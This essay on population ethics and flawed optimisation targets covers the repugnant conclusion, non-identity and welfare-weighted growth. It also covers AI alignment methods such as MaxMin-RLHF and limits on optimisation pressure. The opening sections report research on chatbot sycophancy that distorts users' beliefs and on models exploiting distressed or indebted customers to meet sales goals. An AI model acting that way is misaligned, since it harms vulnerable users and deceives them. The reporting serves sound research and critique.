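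Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations. But even if every one of those users switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the overall approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Because software made up about 40% of all conversations, the overall rate understates the risk for someone seeking personal advice. The rate was also higher when users seemed more vulnerable.

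In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. A company that trained on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues mention another possibility, that some people really want to defer to an assistant.

A potential for distortion doesn't always lead to harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true figure is higher, because someone who regrets taking an assistant's advice may never go back and say so.

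Vulnerable users may not be a fixed group that a company can identify in advance. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) reports a mathematical result that a perfectly rational user can spiral into false beliefs with a sycophantic assistant, even after being warned.

Assistants can also target vulnerable people without any training on ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 models by giving them a business's sales goal and having them talk to customers. In the nine open-source models, exploitation was 6.7 percentage points higher when a customer mentioned distress, and 10.4 points higher when they mentioned money trouble. Customers who seemed to know little were exploited slightly less. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the sales goal, so this behaviour is avoidable.

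Averages can also hide people who would have gained. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a system that predicts which versions of a chatbot will keep users engaged, so that a company can decide which ones to test on real people. One of its measures is whether a user comes back within six hours, which the paper says is not a measure of welfare. The paper also warns that the system could reject a version that helps an under-represented group but barely changes overall engagement, and that none of the reported figures would show this had happened.

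*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that this pattern is general. Developers tune assistants to satisfy individual users and leave it to later audits to find out, for instance, whether some groups get honest criticism while others get only praise. Fixing one bad behaviour may not be enough if the company still profits from engagement, so *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that independent reviewers check how companies train and test their assistants.

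### When an average is a good guide

Averages are often the right guide to a decision, especially when little is at stake. Suppose the coin-tosser bets a fixed £1 each round, winning 50p on heads and losing 40p on tails. After 100 rounds, the average and the median are both a gain of £5. About 86% of players come out ahead, the same share that loses money when players bet everything each round.

Peters and Gell-Mann agree that the average is informative when gains and losses add up in this way, and that they roughly do so for any bet that is tiny compared with a player's wealth. After 100 rounds, a player who bets a quarter of their wealth each round will typically have about 1.9 times their starting wealth, while one who bets half will typically just break even.

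Losses can also even out if different people bear them each time. Suppose the app makes 100 changes, each of which raises the welfare of 98 users by 1 unit and lowers that of the other two by 20. If the two who lose are chosen at random each time, about 95% of users come out ahead overall, and the average gain is 58. If the same two people lose every time, they each lose 2,000 while everyone else gains 100, but the average gain is still 58.

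Compensation can also help. If three players share their wealth equally after every round of the original gamble, their typical wealth grows by about 1.6% a round instead of shrinking by 5%. After 100 rounds, each typically has nearly five times what they started with. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that averages can matter to people in a large group that shares its resources. Insurance works on a similar principle.

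The app's users could do something similar if welfare were as easy to transfer as money. If each of the 98 winners gave up half a unit, the two losers would get 24.5 each and end up 4.5 better off than before. Transfers couldn't fully compensate the losers in the vote between A and B, where the winners gain only 90 in total and the losers lose 200.

People who lose from an AI assistant may have none of these protections. If a chatbot encourages someone to go back to drugs, the loss could be enormous. That person is likely to be at risk again, because whatever made them vulnerable is often still there. The company can't compensate them if it doesn't know who they are, and training that protects the worst-off group also depends on identifying them. Complaints won't always reveal who they are, since some of them will have given the chatbot a thumbs-up.

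## Whether more lives can make up for worse ones

A policy that changes the number of births also changes who is born, so some of the people it affects would exist only with the policy or only without it, and cannot compare the two outcomes. Users who lose out when an app changes a feature can make that comparison, because they would exist either way.

Suppose the valley that yields 1,000 rations a year has 100 residents, each with a welfare of 2.30. They have so many children that the population reaches 368 within their lifetimes, and everyone's welfare falls to 1. Total welfare rises from 230 to 368, but each of the original 100 residents loses 1.30. Since they have lived in the valley both before and after it became crowded, they can reject the crowded version.

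Like Cleo, the 268 newcomers can't reject it in favour of the emptier valley, because they would not exist there. A newcomer could complain about getting less food than her neighbours, because she would exist however they divided the harvest. She could also complain about being born if her life were worse than no life at all, but a welfare of 1 is well above that point.

### People who owe their lives to the choice

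Sixty-nine years after the valley got its better plough, it had 1,830 people with a welfare of 0.09 each. If every couple had only replaced itself, it would have had 1,000 people with a welfare of 0.69 each. Yet very few of the 1,830 could say that smaller families would have made them better off, because most of them would never have been born. Couples who want fewer children have them at different times, and a child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm. After three generations, the two populations would have few people in common.

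This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells his own example of a community that decides to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the decision also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live badly later would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, the decision didn't make any of them worse off.

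Many people believe that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, a view philosophers call the person-affecting intuition. Together with the non-identity problem, this intuition implies that the community did nothing wrong. Few people can accept that conclusion, though some philosophers do. Other philosophers drop the intuition and judge outcomes regardless of who is in them, argue that a choice can harm people without leaving them worse off than they would have been, or blame the community for its motives rather than for the results.

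The same problem arises in real cases. Many Romanians born in 1967 exist because of the abortion ban. They can object to their overcrowded schools, since the government could have built more, but they can't say that the ban left them worse off. Their mothers can say this of themselves, because they would have existed without the ban. Similarly, a lame broiler could not have been a healthy jungle fowl, because it owes its genes to the breeding that made it lame. But if its life is worse than no life, it would have been better for the bird if nobody had bred it.

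Rejecting a large, poor population can mean different things depending on who rejects it. Residents who would exist either way can prefer the smaller population for their own sake. People who would exist only in the larger one can reject it for their own sake only if their lives would be worse than nothing. Anyone, including an outsider, can judge that the smaller population is the better outcome, but making that judgment doesn't require being worse off in the larger one.

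### From mere addition to the repugnant conclusion

Parfit also gave an argument that a large enough population with very poor lives is better than a small one with excellent lives. It starts from outcome A, which might be ten people with a welfare of 8 each.

| Outcome | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| A+ | 10 at 8 and 10 at 4 | 120 | 6 |
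| B | 20 at 6.4 | 128 | 6.4 |
| B+ | 20 at 6.4 and 20 at 3.2 | 192 | 4.8 |
| C | 40 at 5.12 | 205 | 5.12 |
| After 10 rounds | 10,240 at 0.86 | 8,800 | 0.86 |
| After 20 rounds | 10.5 million at 0.09 | 967,000 | 0.09 |

In A+, the original ten people have the same lives as in A, and ten other people exist whose lives are less good but still worth living. Parfit called this change a mere addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* presents it as reasonable to think that A+ is better than A, or at least not worse, because adding lives worth living can't make an outcome worse.

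B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, and slightly better off than the average in A+. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, describes it as hard to deny that B is better than A+, because B has a higher total, a higher average and more equality. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, it seems to follow that B is better than A.

The same two steps lead from B to C and onwards. Each round in the table doubles the number of people and cuts their welfare by a fifth. After 20 rounds, 10.5 million people each have a welfare of 0.09, and by this argument that outcome is better than ten people at 8. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In his formulation, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, even though its members' lives are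 barely worth living.

Nobody in A loses anything when A becomes A+, but when A+ becomes B, the original ten each lose 1.6. They can reject B, but anyone who objects on their behalf has to explain why their loss matters more than the 2.4 that each of the other ten gains, because all 20 people exist in both A+ and B.

How repugnant the conclusion seems depends on what a barely worthwhile life is like. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, describes several kinds. Such a life might last a single ecstatic hour. It might be as long as ours, with wonderful experiences that only just outweigh terrible ones. Or it might be drab, with nothing bad in it and hardly anything good, which he had earlier illustrated with muzak and potatoes. He found the ecstatic hour much less repugnant because some of the best things in life would still exist.

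### What each theory would do with the valley

Philosophers have proposed many ways to rank populations of different sizes. Applied to the valley, their targets would lead to very different populations.

| Target | People | Rations each | Welfare each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 368 | 2.72 | 1 |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 1 | 135 | 7.39 | 2 |
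| Average welfare | 1 | 1,000 | 6.91 |

Almost nobody defends headcount as a measure of how good an outcome is. The total view favors large populations more than the other main theories do, but even on this view, a life with a welfare of minus 4 makes the outcome worse by 4. On the same view, the valley with 1,000 people at subsistence is worth exactly as much as an empty valley, and if broilers' lives are worse than nothing, their huge numbers make the world worse.

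On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare. If Cleo has a good life and nobody else loses by it, it would be odd for her life to count for nothing. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) lists three modest assumptions that together imply the total view, given some technical conditions. The first is that, among a fixed group of people, a change that benefits some and harms none is an improvement. The second is that society doesn't prefer inequality. The third is that adding someone who values being alive, with no effect on anyone else, doesn't make things worse.

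The total view's worst implication is the repugnant conclusion. Parfit compares the enormous population to a vast heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each, which can hold more milk than a few full ones. The valley never reaches that point, because each round of his argument multiplies total welfare by 1.6, and no fixed harvest could support that for long. A planner who followed the total view there would stop at 368 people, each with nearly three times the rations they need to survive. But this could still require the original 100 residents to give up more than half of their welfare for people who would otherwise never have existed.

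The average view avoids that, because it implies that greater numbers never make up for a lower standard of living. But it also implies what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people who wish they were dead than people who are glad to be alive. *In Defense of Repugnance* gives the example of a million people at a welfare of 100. Adding a million people at minus 10, who wish they were dead, lowers the average to 45, while adding two million people at plus 10, who are glad to be alive, lowers it to 40.

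Judging a population by its average welfare implies that the world would improve if people with good but below-average lives disappeared. And if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, whether a couple should have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

A critical-level view adds up each person's welfare minus some threshold. With a threshold of 1, a valley of N people scores N × (ln(1,000 ÷ N) − 1). Each newcomer reduces other people's combined welfare by about 1, so the newcomer's own welfare must exceed the threshold by at least that much to raise the score. The score therefore peaks where each person has a welfare of 2, at about 135 people. A barely worthwhile life falls below the threshold and lowers the score, so no number of such lives can outweigh a small, happy population.

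But a critical level brings back the sadistic conclusion. If the level is 1, adding 100 people with a welfare of 0.5 changes the score by 100 × (0.5 − 1) = −50, while adding ten people with a welfare of −3 changes it by only −40. The theory therefore ranks adding the ten people who would rather not have been born above adding the 100 whose lives are worth living. Lowering the critical level makes this less troubling, but Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that it also brings the theory closer to the repugnant conclusion, because a vast number of people barely above the level would still outscore any small population.

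Parfit thought the word "sadistic" unfair, since people who hold this view would regret the existence of the miserable ten. He still couldn't see how the view could be true. A milder version says that lives between zero and the threshold are neither good nor bad. Parfit objected that it would then be no worse if people had lives that were barely worth living when their lives could have been nearly good. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* describes a further variant, in which adding someone whose welfare falls within a certain range makes the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

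### The neutral view of new people

Many people don't accept the starting point these theories share. They think morality is about the people who exist, and that nobody has a moral reason to create more. In the 1970s the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". This view fits the idea of rejection well, because under it the original 100 residents have a complaint and people who were never born do not.

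The idea that adding a person is neutral is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose it means that adding a person leaves an outcome exactly as good as before. Greaves, following the philosopher John Broome, compares adding someone with a welfare of 5 to adding the same person with a welfare of 100. If each outcome were exactly as good as adding nobody, the two would be equally good, but the second is clearly better.

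Another approach is to count only some people. A theory that counts only those alive today gives no reason to prefer a blissful future to a hellish one if everyone in it has yet to be born. A theory that counts only people who will exist whatever we decide has a similar problem in the valley. It implies that no one should be added when there are 100 residents, but once there are 368, it doesn't treat the crowding that has already happened as bad. It also gives little guidance on how well the residents' replacements should live after the present residents have died.

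Under a subtler version, the best outcome is the one with the least harm, measured by how far each person who exists falls short of the best life they could have had. Having a child with a welfare of 50 then involves no harm if the only alternative is not having the child. But suppose the parents could also give the same child a welfare of 60 by giving up some of their own welfare. The life at 50 now falls 10 short, so it counts as worse than not having the child, although nothing about that life has changed. Greaves adds a more serious problem. If two futures contain entirely different people, they count as equally good under this theory, however badly one of them goes. Defenders have proposed refinements that compare people across such futures.

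### Why every theory has a bad implication

The mere addition argument shows that four appealing claims can't all be true. The first is that adding worthwhile lives at nobody's expense doesn't make things worse. The second is that, of two populations of the same size, one with equal welfare and a higher total is better than one with unequal welfare and a lower total. The third is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The fourth is that the repugnant conclusion is false.

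Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, has proved a series of stronger results of this kind, including one in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). Each shows that no ranking of populations can meet all of a short list of conditions that most people would accept. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* tabulates the conditions behind six of the theorems. All six include the condition that one population is better than another of the same size if its members are all equally well off and each is better off than everyone in the other. Other conditions rule out, roughly, preferring to add miserable lives over good ones, or giving one person absolute priority over any number of others.

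Denying that mere additions are harmless doesn't avoid all of the theorems. Greaves notes that some of them replace that claim with a ban on the sadistic conclusion, a requirement that is harder to give up.

The philosopher Ted Sider described, as a counterexample, a theory he did not believe. It ranks people from best off to worst off and gives each one less weight than the one before, so even an infinite number of barely worthwhile lives adds up to a small, finite value. The theory therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion, and it still counts adding a good life as an improvement. But it can rank an unequal outcome above an equal one that contains more welfare. Suppose the weight halves each time, and that Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20. Their score is 100 + 10 = 110. If both had 65 instead, it would be 65 + 32.5 = 97.5.

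Every theorem has a condition that rules out the repugnant conclusion or something very close to it, so a person who accepts those conclusions can reject that condition in each theorem. The total view meets all the other conditions. This is a strong argument for the total view, provided the other conditions are more certain than the badness of the repugnant conclusion.

Parfit tried a different solution in his 2016 paper, based on the idea that many comparisons of value are imprecise. For example, being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being a fairly successful writer is clearly worse than being a slightly more successful one. Similarly, even if each population in a long series is no worse than the one before it, the last may still be worse than the first.

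Parfit added that a large population with excellent lives could be better than any number of people with much less good lives, even though each of those lives makes the world better. This avoids the repugnant conclusion without claiming that some good lives are worthless. The drawback becomes clearer if probabilities matter in the ordinary way, because even a tiny increase in the chance of the excellent population would then outweigh any number of decent lives.

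### Whether a theory has to avoid the repugnant conclusion

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, including Greaves, Broome and Dean Spears, one of the economists behind *After the Spike*. They agreed that a theory can be minimally adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion, and that other properties of a theory may be decisive. They did not endorse the repugnant conclusion, the total view or any population policy.

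They agree for different reasons, and some reject the others' reasons. Some distrust the feeling of repugnance. People can't picture very large numbers, and may underestimate how much a small value adds up to over billions of lives. They may also imagine themselves in each population and favour the one they would rather live in. Or they may think of a barely worthwhile life as bad, when by definition it is slightly good.

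Another response is that the conclusion may not matter in practice, since it assumes there is no limit to how many people could exist. Theories that imply it might give the same answers as theories that avoid it for every choice anyone will actually face. The valley example only partly supports this. Under the total view, the best population for the valley doesn't have lives barely worth living, but it is still nearly three times as large as the best population under a critical level of 1.

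The point about large numbers did not persuade Parfit. He wrote that we don't need to picture a trillion people to understand the belief that no number of drab lives would be better than many excellent ones. Late in life, however, he decided that he had been wrong to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

The statement by 29 people makes it harder to dismiss a theory just because it implies the repugnant conclusion, especially since rival theories have implications that are about as bad. But it can't settle a philosophical question, and several of the 29 had already defended the total view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on non-identity reports that most moral philosophers still share Parfit's first reaction.

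### Losses that nobody is compensated for

A person may reasonably accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the same person gets both the pain and the benefit. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning to society as a whole, as if everyone's gains and losses belonged to one person, and so don't take seriously the fact that people are separate. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If we sacrifice one person to benefit others, he argued, the loss and the gains go to different people, and there is no larger social being that comes out ahead.

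In the valley, each of the original 100 residents loses 1.30 and gains nothing from the rise in total welfare. The objection seems particularly strong when the gains go to people who would otherwise never have existed, because nobody would have been deprived if the residents had not made the sacrifice.

The objection applies equally when the population stays the same, for example when an app's new version benefits 98 users and badly harms two. It applies to averages as well as totals.

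Nozick answered by limiting what anyone may do to a person, however much good it would bring about. Such a limit would rule out Romania's abortion ban even if the ban had raised total welfare. But a government that coerces nobody couldn't use it to decide whether to hope for a larger or smaller population. Greaves argues that philosophers who accept such limits still need some way to rank outcomes. She adds that the impossibility theorems have close counterparts about which outcome we ought to choose, so we couldn't escape the problem by giving up the idea that one outcome is better than another.

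T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to judge actions without adding up people's interests. On this view, an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives. Disliking a principle's effects isn't enough to reasonably reject it. For example, Ben may dislike having to share his land with Cleo and still be unable to reasonably reject a principle that lets her parents have a child.

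Each of the 100 residents could object to a principle that required them to keep having children until total welfare peaked, because it would lower their welfare by 1.30 and take away control over their own family. If the residents don't adopt the principle, the 268 extra people never exist, so they can't object. The residents' objection therefore prevails, however many extra people there would have been.

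The non-identity problem complicates the case of later generations. Hardly any of the 1,830 people in the crowded valley are worse off because of their ancestors' large families, since hardly any of them would otherwise have existed. Followers of Scanlon can reply that we should consider the objections of whoever is living in the valley by then, regardless of who they turn out to be. Someone in that position has a reason to reject a principle that lets earlier generations crowd the land. This seems a fair way to protect future people's standard of living, but it assumes that somebody will be in that position, so it gives little guidance about how many people there should be.

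### Choosing without knowing whether you exist

Rawls also proposed that we choose the rules of a society as if from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which person in it we would be. He thought people behind the veil would protect the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should maximise average welfare. In the valley, that person would choose a population of one and be certain of a welfare of 6.91.

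The choice changes if the veil also hides whether you will be born. Suppose there are 1,000 possible people, each with an equal chance of being born, and that never being born counts as zero welfare.

| People in the valley | Chance of being born | Welfare if born | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.007 |
| 135 | 13.5% | 2 | 0.27 |
| 368 | 36.8% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

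Expected welfare is now highest with 368 people, the same number as under the total view, because expected welfare here is total welfare divided by 1,000. Adhami and colleagues mention a more elaborate version by De la Croix and Doepke, in which a fixed number of souls may be born, not born, or born more than once. Depending on the details, this version reproduces several theories, including the total view.

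The veil of ignorance can't decide between the average and the total view by itself, because we first have to settle whether the people behind it include those who may never be born. People who are never born don't exist to miss out on anything, so someone who already doubts that creating a happy person benefits that person will see no reason to include them.

### Counting people in economic growth

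Economists usually measure progress by income or consumption per head, which doesn't count additional lives as a gain. Adhami and colleagues calculated growth since 1960 under the total view to show how much depends on it, without claiming that the view is correct.

They start from total welfare, N × u(c), where N is the number of people and u(c) is the annual welfare of someone who consumes c. One per cent more people raises this total by 1%. One per cent more consumption each usually raises it by less, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. They express everything in terms of consumption:

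welfare growth = v × population growth + growth in consumption per head.

The weight v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The estimate uses the American government's value of a statistical life, which comes from studies of how much extra pay workers need to take slightly riskier jobs. For 2006 this value was $7.4 million. A middle-aged American could expect to live about 40 more years, so a year of life was worth about $185,000, or 4.87 times the average consumption of $38,000.

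They then assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, as in the valley, so v is lower in poorer countries. For example, v is about 2.6 at a tenth of American consumption in 2006. It averages 2.7 across the 101 countries in their data over the whole period.

From 1960 to 2019, consumption per head in these countries grew by an average of 2.1% a year, while the measure that includes population grew by 6.2%. Population growth accounted for about two-thirds of that 6.2%. The next table gives average yearly growth for some of the countries.

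| Country | Consumption per head | Population | Welfare, counting population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 8.6% |
| South Africa | 1.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| China | 3.8% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Ethiopia | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 3.7% |

Consumption per head rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30%. Mexico therefore ranks above Japan on the new measure, which also counts people. China drops from around the 90th percentile of the 101 countries to about the 45th. In the 2010s, Japan's consumption per head grew by 0.4% a year, but its population was shrinking, so the new measure fell by 0.3% a year. Worldwide, consumption per head has risen about 20-fold since 1500, and the new measure about 3,700-fold.

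These estimates depend heavily on the level of consumption at which a life becomes worth living. The formula implies a level of about $290 a year. If the value of a statistical life were half as high, that level would rise to about $3,400, and the average life in 67 of the 101 countries in 1960 would have counted as not worth living. Population growth in those countries would have reduced welfare. Adhami and colleagues find such values implausible, so when they test a lower value of life, they also change the shape of the welfare curve to prevent negative results. With countries weighted by population, average growth in the new measure then falls from 5.9% to 4.4% a year, still well above the 2.8% for consumption per head. Another plausible curve raises average growth to 15.8%, and Ethiopia's to 30.4%.

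The method also assumes that people value having been born as much as living longer. If an American would need about 5% more consumption to accept a life 1% shorter, Adhami and colleagues assume that the same person would need the same increase to accept a 1% chance of never having existed. We can infer something from workers' wages about how they value the rest of their lives, but not what someone would give up behind a veil of ignorance to make sure of being born.

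Adhami and colleagues say their results can't show whether birth rates are too low, because they leave out how an extra person affects everyone else through pollution or new ideas. But a government that used the measure as a target would have a strong reason to want more people. If each 1% increase in population reduced everyone's consumption by 1%, the measure would still rise wherever v was above 1. The same is true in the valley, where v is each person's welfare. At the average v of 2.7, a policy that increased the population by 1% would raise the measure by 1.7%, even though it made every existing resident poorer.

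## Ways to repair an aggregate target and their limits

An obvious way to repair a headcount target is to target total welfare instead. In the valley with 1,000 rations, a ruler who maximises total welfare stops at 368 people with a welfare of 1 each, instead of continuing to 1,000 people with a welfare of 0. But someone then has to assign a number to each person's welfare.

Suppose an official interviews every resident and overstates everyone's welfare by the same amount, b, perhaps because residents are afraid to complain. The ruler then maximises N × (ln(1,000 ÷ N) + b), which peaks at 368 × e^b people, up to the limit of 1,000.

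| Error in the survey | People | True welfare each | True total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understates by 1 | 135 | 2 | 271 |
| None | 368 | 1 | 368 |
| Overstates by 0.5 | 607 | 0.5 | 303 |
| Overstates by 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Overstating each resident's welfare by one point turns a ruler who maximises total welfare into one who maximises headcount. If the error is b points, every extra resident adds b points of imaginary welfare to the total, which gives the ruler a reason to increase the population. An official whose salary depends on the total has a financial incentive to make this error.

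If everyone's welfare is mismeasured by the same amount, a ruler who maximises average welfare still chooses one person with 1,000 rations. But an official can raise the measured average by leaving people out. If three residents have welfare levels of 14, 2 and 2, the average is 6, and omitting the interview notes of one resident at level 2 raises it to 8.

Measuring welfare inaccurately can still be better than not measuring it. With a survey that overstates welfare by half a point, the valley keeps most of the total welfare that maximising headcount would destroy.

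### A floor under everyone

A ruler can also keep headcount as the target but accept a welfare floor, a minimum level of individual welfare. If everyone must have at least two rations, headcount peaks at 500. Total welfare is then 347, or 94% of the highest possible total, and nobody has to measure anything except rations.

All 500 people end up exactly at the floor of two rations, with a welfare of about 0.69. A floor limits how low an optimiser will push an omitted attribute, but gives the optimiser no reason to stop above that limit. If the harvest doubles, the ruler adds another 500 people and everyone still has two rations.

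People will end up living at the floor, so it has to be high enough for a life they would accept. A floor of 1.1 rations leads to 909 people with a welfare of about 0.1 each. A floor of four leads to 250 people at 1.39 each, for a total of 347. A floor of two gives the same total, so we can't use total welfare to decide which of those two floors is better.

A floor also protects only the conditions it specifies. The ruler could still make residents work every day of the year if that didn't reduce their numbers. Similarly, a rule that gave each broiler more space would not stop breeders from selecting birds with weak legs.

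Bad harvests also make the promise harder to keep. If the valley yields only 800 rations one year, 500 people can't all have two. To keep the promise every year, the ruler has to plan for the worst harvest and limit the population to 400 people, who will have 2.5 rations each in a normal year.

The rule must also cover what happens if the ruler gets this wrong. If it only requires that every resident get at least two rations, the ruler can comply by feeding 400 people and driving out the other 100.

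### Putting the worst off first

An optimiser could instead maximise the welfare of whoever is worst off. It would then choose three people with welfare of 6 each over three people at 14, 2 and 2. It would also reject the app's new version, which made two users worse off by 20 units each, unless those two had been much better off than everyone else.

In the valley, where everyone shares equally, maximising the welfare of the worst-off person leads to a single resident with 1,000 rations, because a second would halve that share. If residents have welfare levels of 8, 8 and 3, the ruler can raise the minimum from 3 to 8 by getting rid of the third. A worst-off target is safe only if it covers a fixed list of people whom the optimiser can't remove.

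AI developers come closer to meeting that condition, because their users already exist. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) adapts chatbot training to help the worst-off group of raters. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the chatbot, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward.

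They first tried this by having GPT-2, a small language model, write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the choices favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while those from MaxMin-RLHF were both positive and short. This was an easy case, since a single review can satisfy both groups.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, this fell to 42%, which is worse than chance.

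Chakraborty and colleagues then compared each trained assistant with the original model. In one pair of groups, the MaxMin assistant won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. An assistant trained with ordinary RLHF on evenly split raters won 56% and 52%. MaxMin therefore did better for the second group without doing worse for the first, although the test used only 50 prompts and GPT-4 was also the judge.

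A small group supplies few choices, so the reward model trained on them may be inaccurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that under MaxMin-RLHF, a minority did roughly as well as the majority only when it made up about 20% of raters. Their method uses everyone's choices to learn which features of an answer people care about, then uses each group's choices to estimate how much that group cares about each feature.

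They tested both methods on film reviews and on school math problems. In the math task, the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted long, step-by-step explanations, though both cared about correctness. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of raters | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
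| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing information helped the smallest minorities most. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%. An assistant trained on the groups' true preferences scored much higher than either method, at 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for mathematics.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, protect every group on a list instead of only the worst-off one. The groups can overlap, and the assistant can answer different users differently. Suppose half the users get a welfare of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half the reverse. Giving all users the same mix of answers always produces an average welfare of 0.5, while giving each half its preferred answer raises the average to 1.

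They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison from each person. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, versus 1.28 for Nash learning. That group therefore got roughly 93% of the welfare its own best fixed mix of coffees would have given it, compared with about 78% under Nash learning.

The number of comparisons required rises only slowly as the list of groups gets longer, but a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons as one that makes up 10%. The developer must also list the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to. The method also relies on people preferring what is good for them, so it would not have protected the users who gave a thumbs-up to a therapy chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs.

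### Optimising less

Headcount and total welfare rise together in the valley until the population reaches 368. After that, headcount keeps rising, so the ruler cannot tell from it that total welfare has stopped rising.

One way to limit an optimiser is to forbid it to change anything its target omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in the target is then an equal gain in utility, provided the target correctly values the attributes it includes. If the valley has 100 people with ten rations each, the ruler can't add anyone until the harvest grows. If the harvest doubles, the valley can have 200 people, still with ten rations each.

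This restriction protects whatever people already have, however bad it is. If the valley starts with 1,000 people on one ration each, doubling the harvest leads to 2,000 people on one ration each. The restriction can also prevent improvements. On the website that recommends posts, variety and well-being both start at 7, and their squares use up 98 of the 100 units available. If neither may fall, revenue and engagement stay at 1 and utility stays at 16, although it could reach 20 without the restriction.

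Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that a designer can't easily tell a robot to leave a large set of unlisted attributes unchanged. Researchers have tried limiting a robot's overall effect on the world, but this is hard to do reliably.

A softer limit penalises the optimiser for departing from its default behaviour, as in the Goldilocks' law of Marklund and colleagues. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 settlement plans that look equally good, and would by default pick one at random. Of these plans, 500 lead to a population of 100, 499 to 368, and one to 1,000. An optimiser learns each plan's headcount and favours the higher ones. In Marklund and colleagues' formula, it chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(λ × headcount), where λ is the optimisation pressure.

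| λ | Chance of the 1,000-person plan | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.005 | 3.6% | 327 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 176 |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 1 |

A little pressure (λ) helps, because it mostly favours plans that lead to 368 people over plans that lead to 100. Doubling λ from 0.005 to 0.01 makes the result much worse than picking at random. The safe amount also depends on how rare the bad plans are, so a ruler who doesn't know how many there are can't tell which λ is safe. For example, if ten plans led to 1,000 people and 490 led to 368, a λ of 0.005 would give a result of 246, below the 295 from a random choice.

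AI developers limit optimization pressure by keeping a model close to its original version or by stopping its training early. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the harm from an imperfect reward grows as the reward's errors get larger and as the penalty for moving away from the original model gets weaker. The paper also gives a way to predict how far training can raise a reward, using only samples from the original model. This prediction doesn't measure whether a higher reward would make people better off.

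Marklund and colleagues note that both ways of limiting pressure also limit how much good a system can do. A cautious ruler who stops at 200 people reaches a total welfare of 322 instead of 368.

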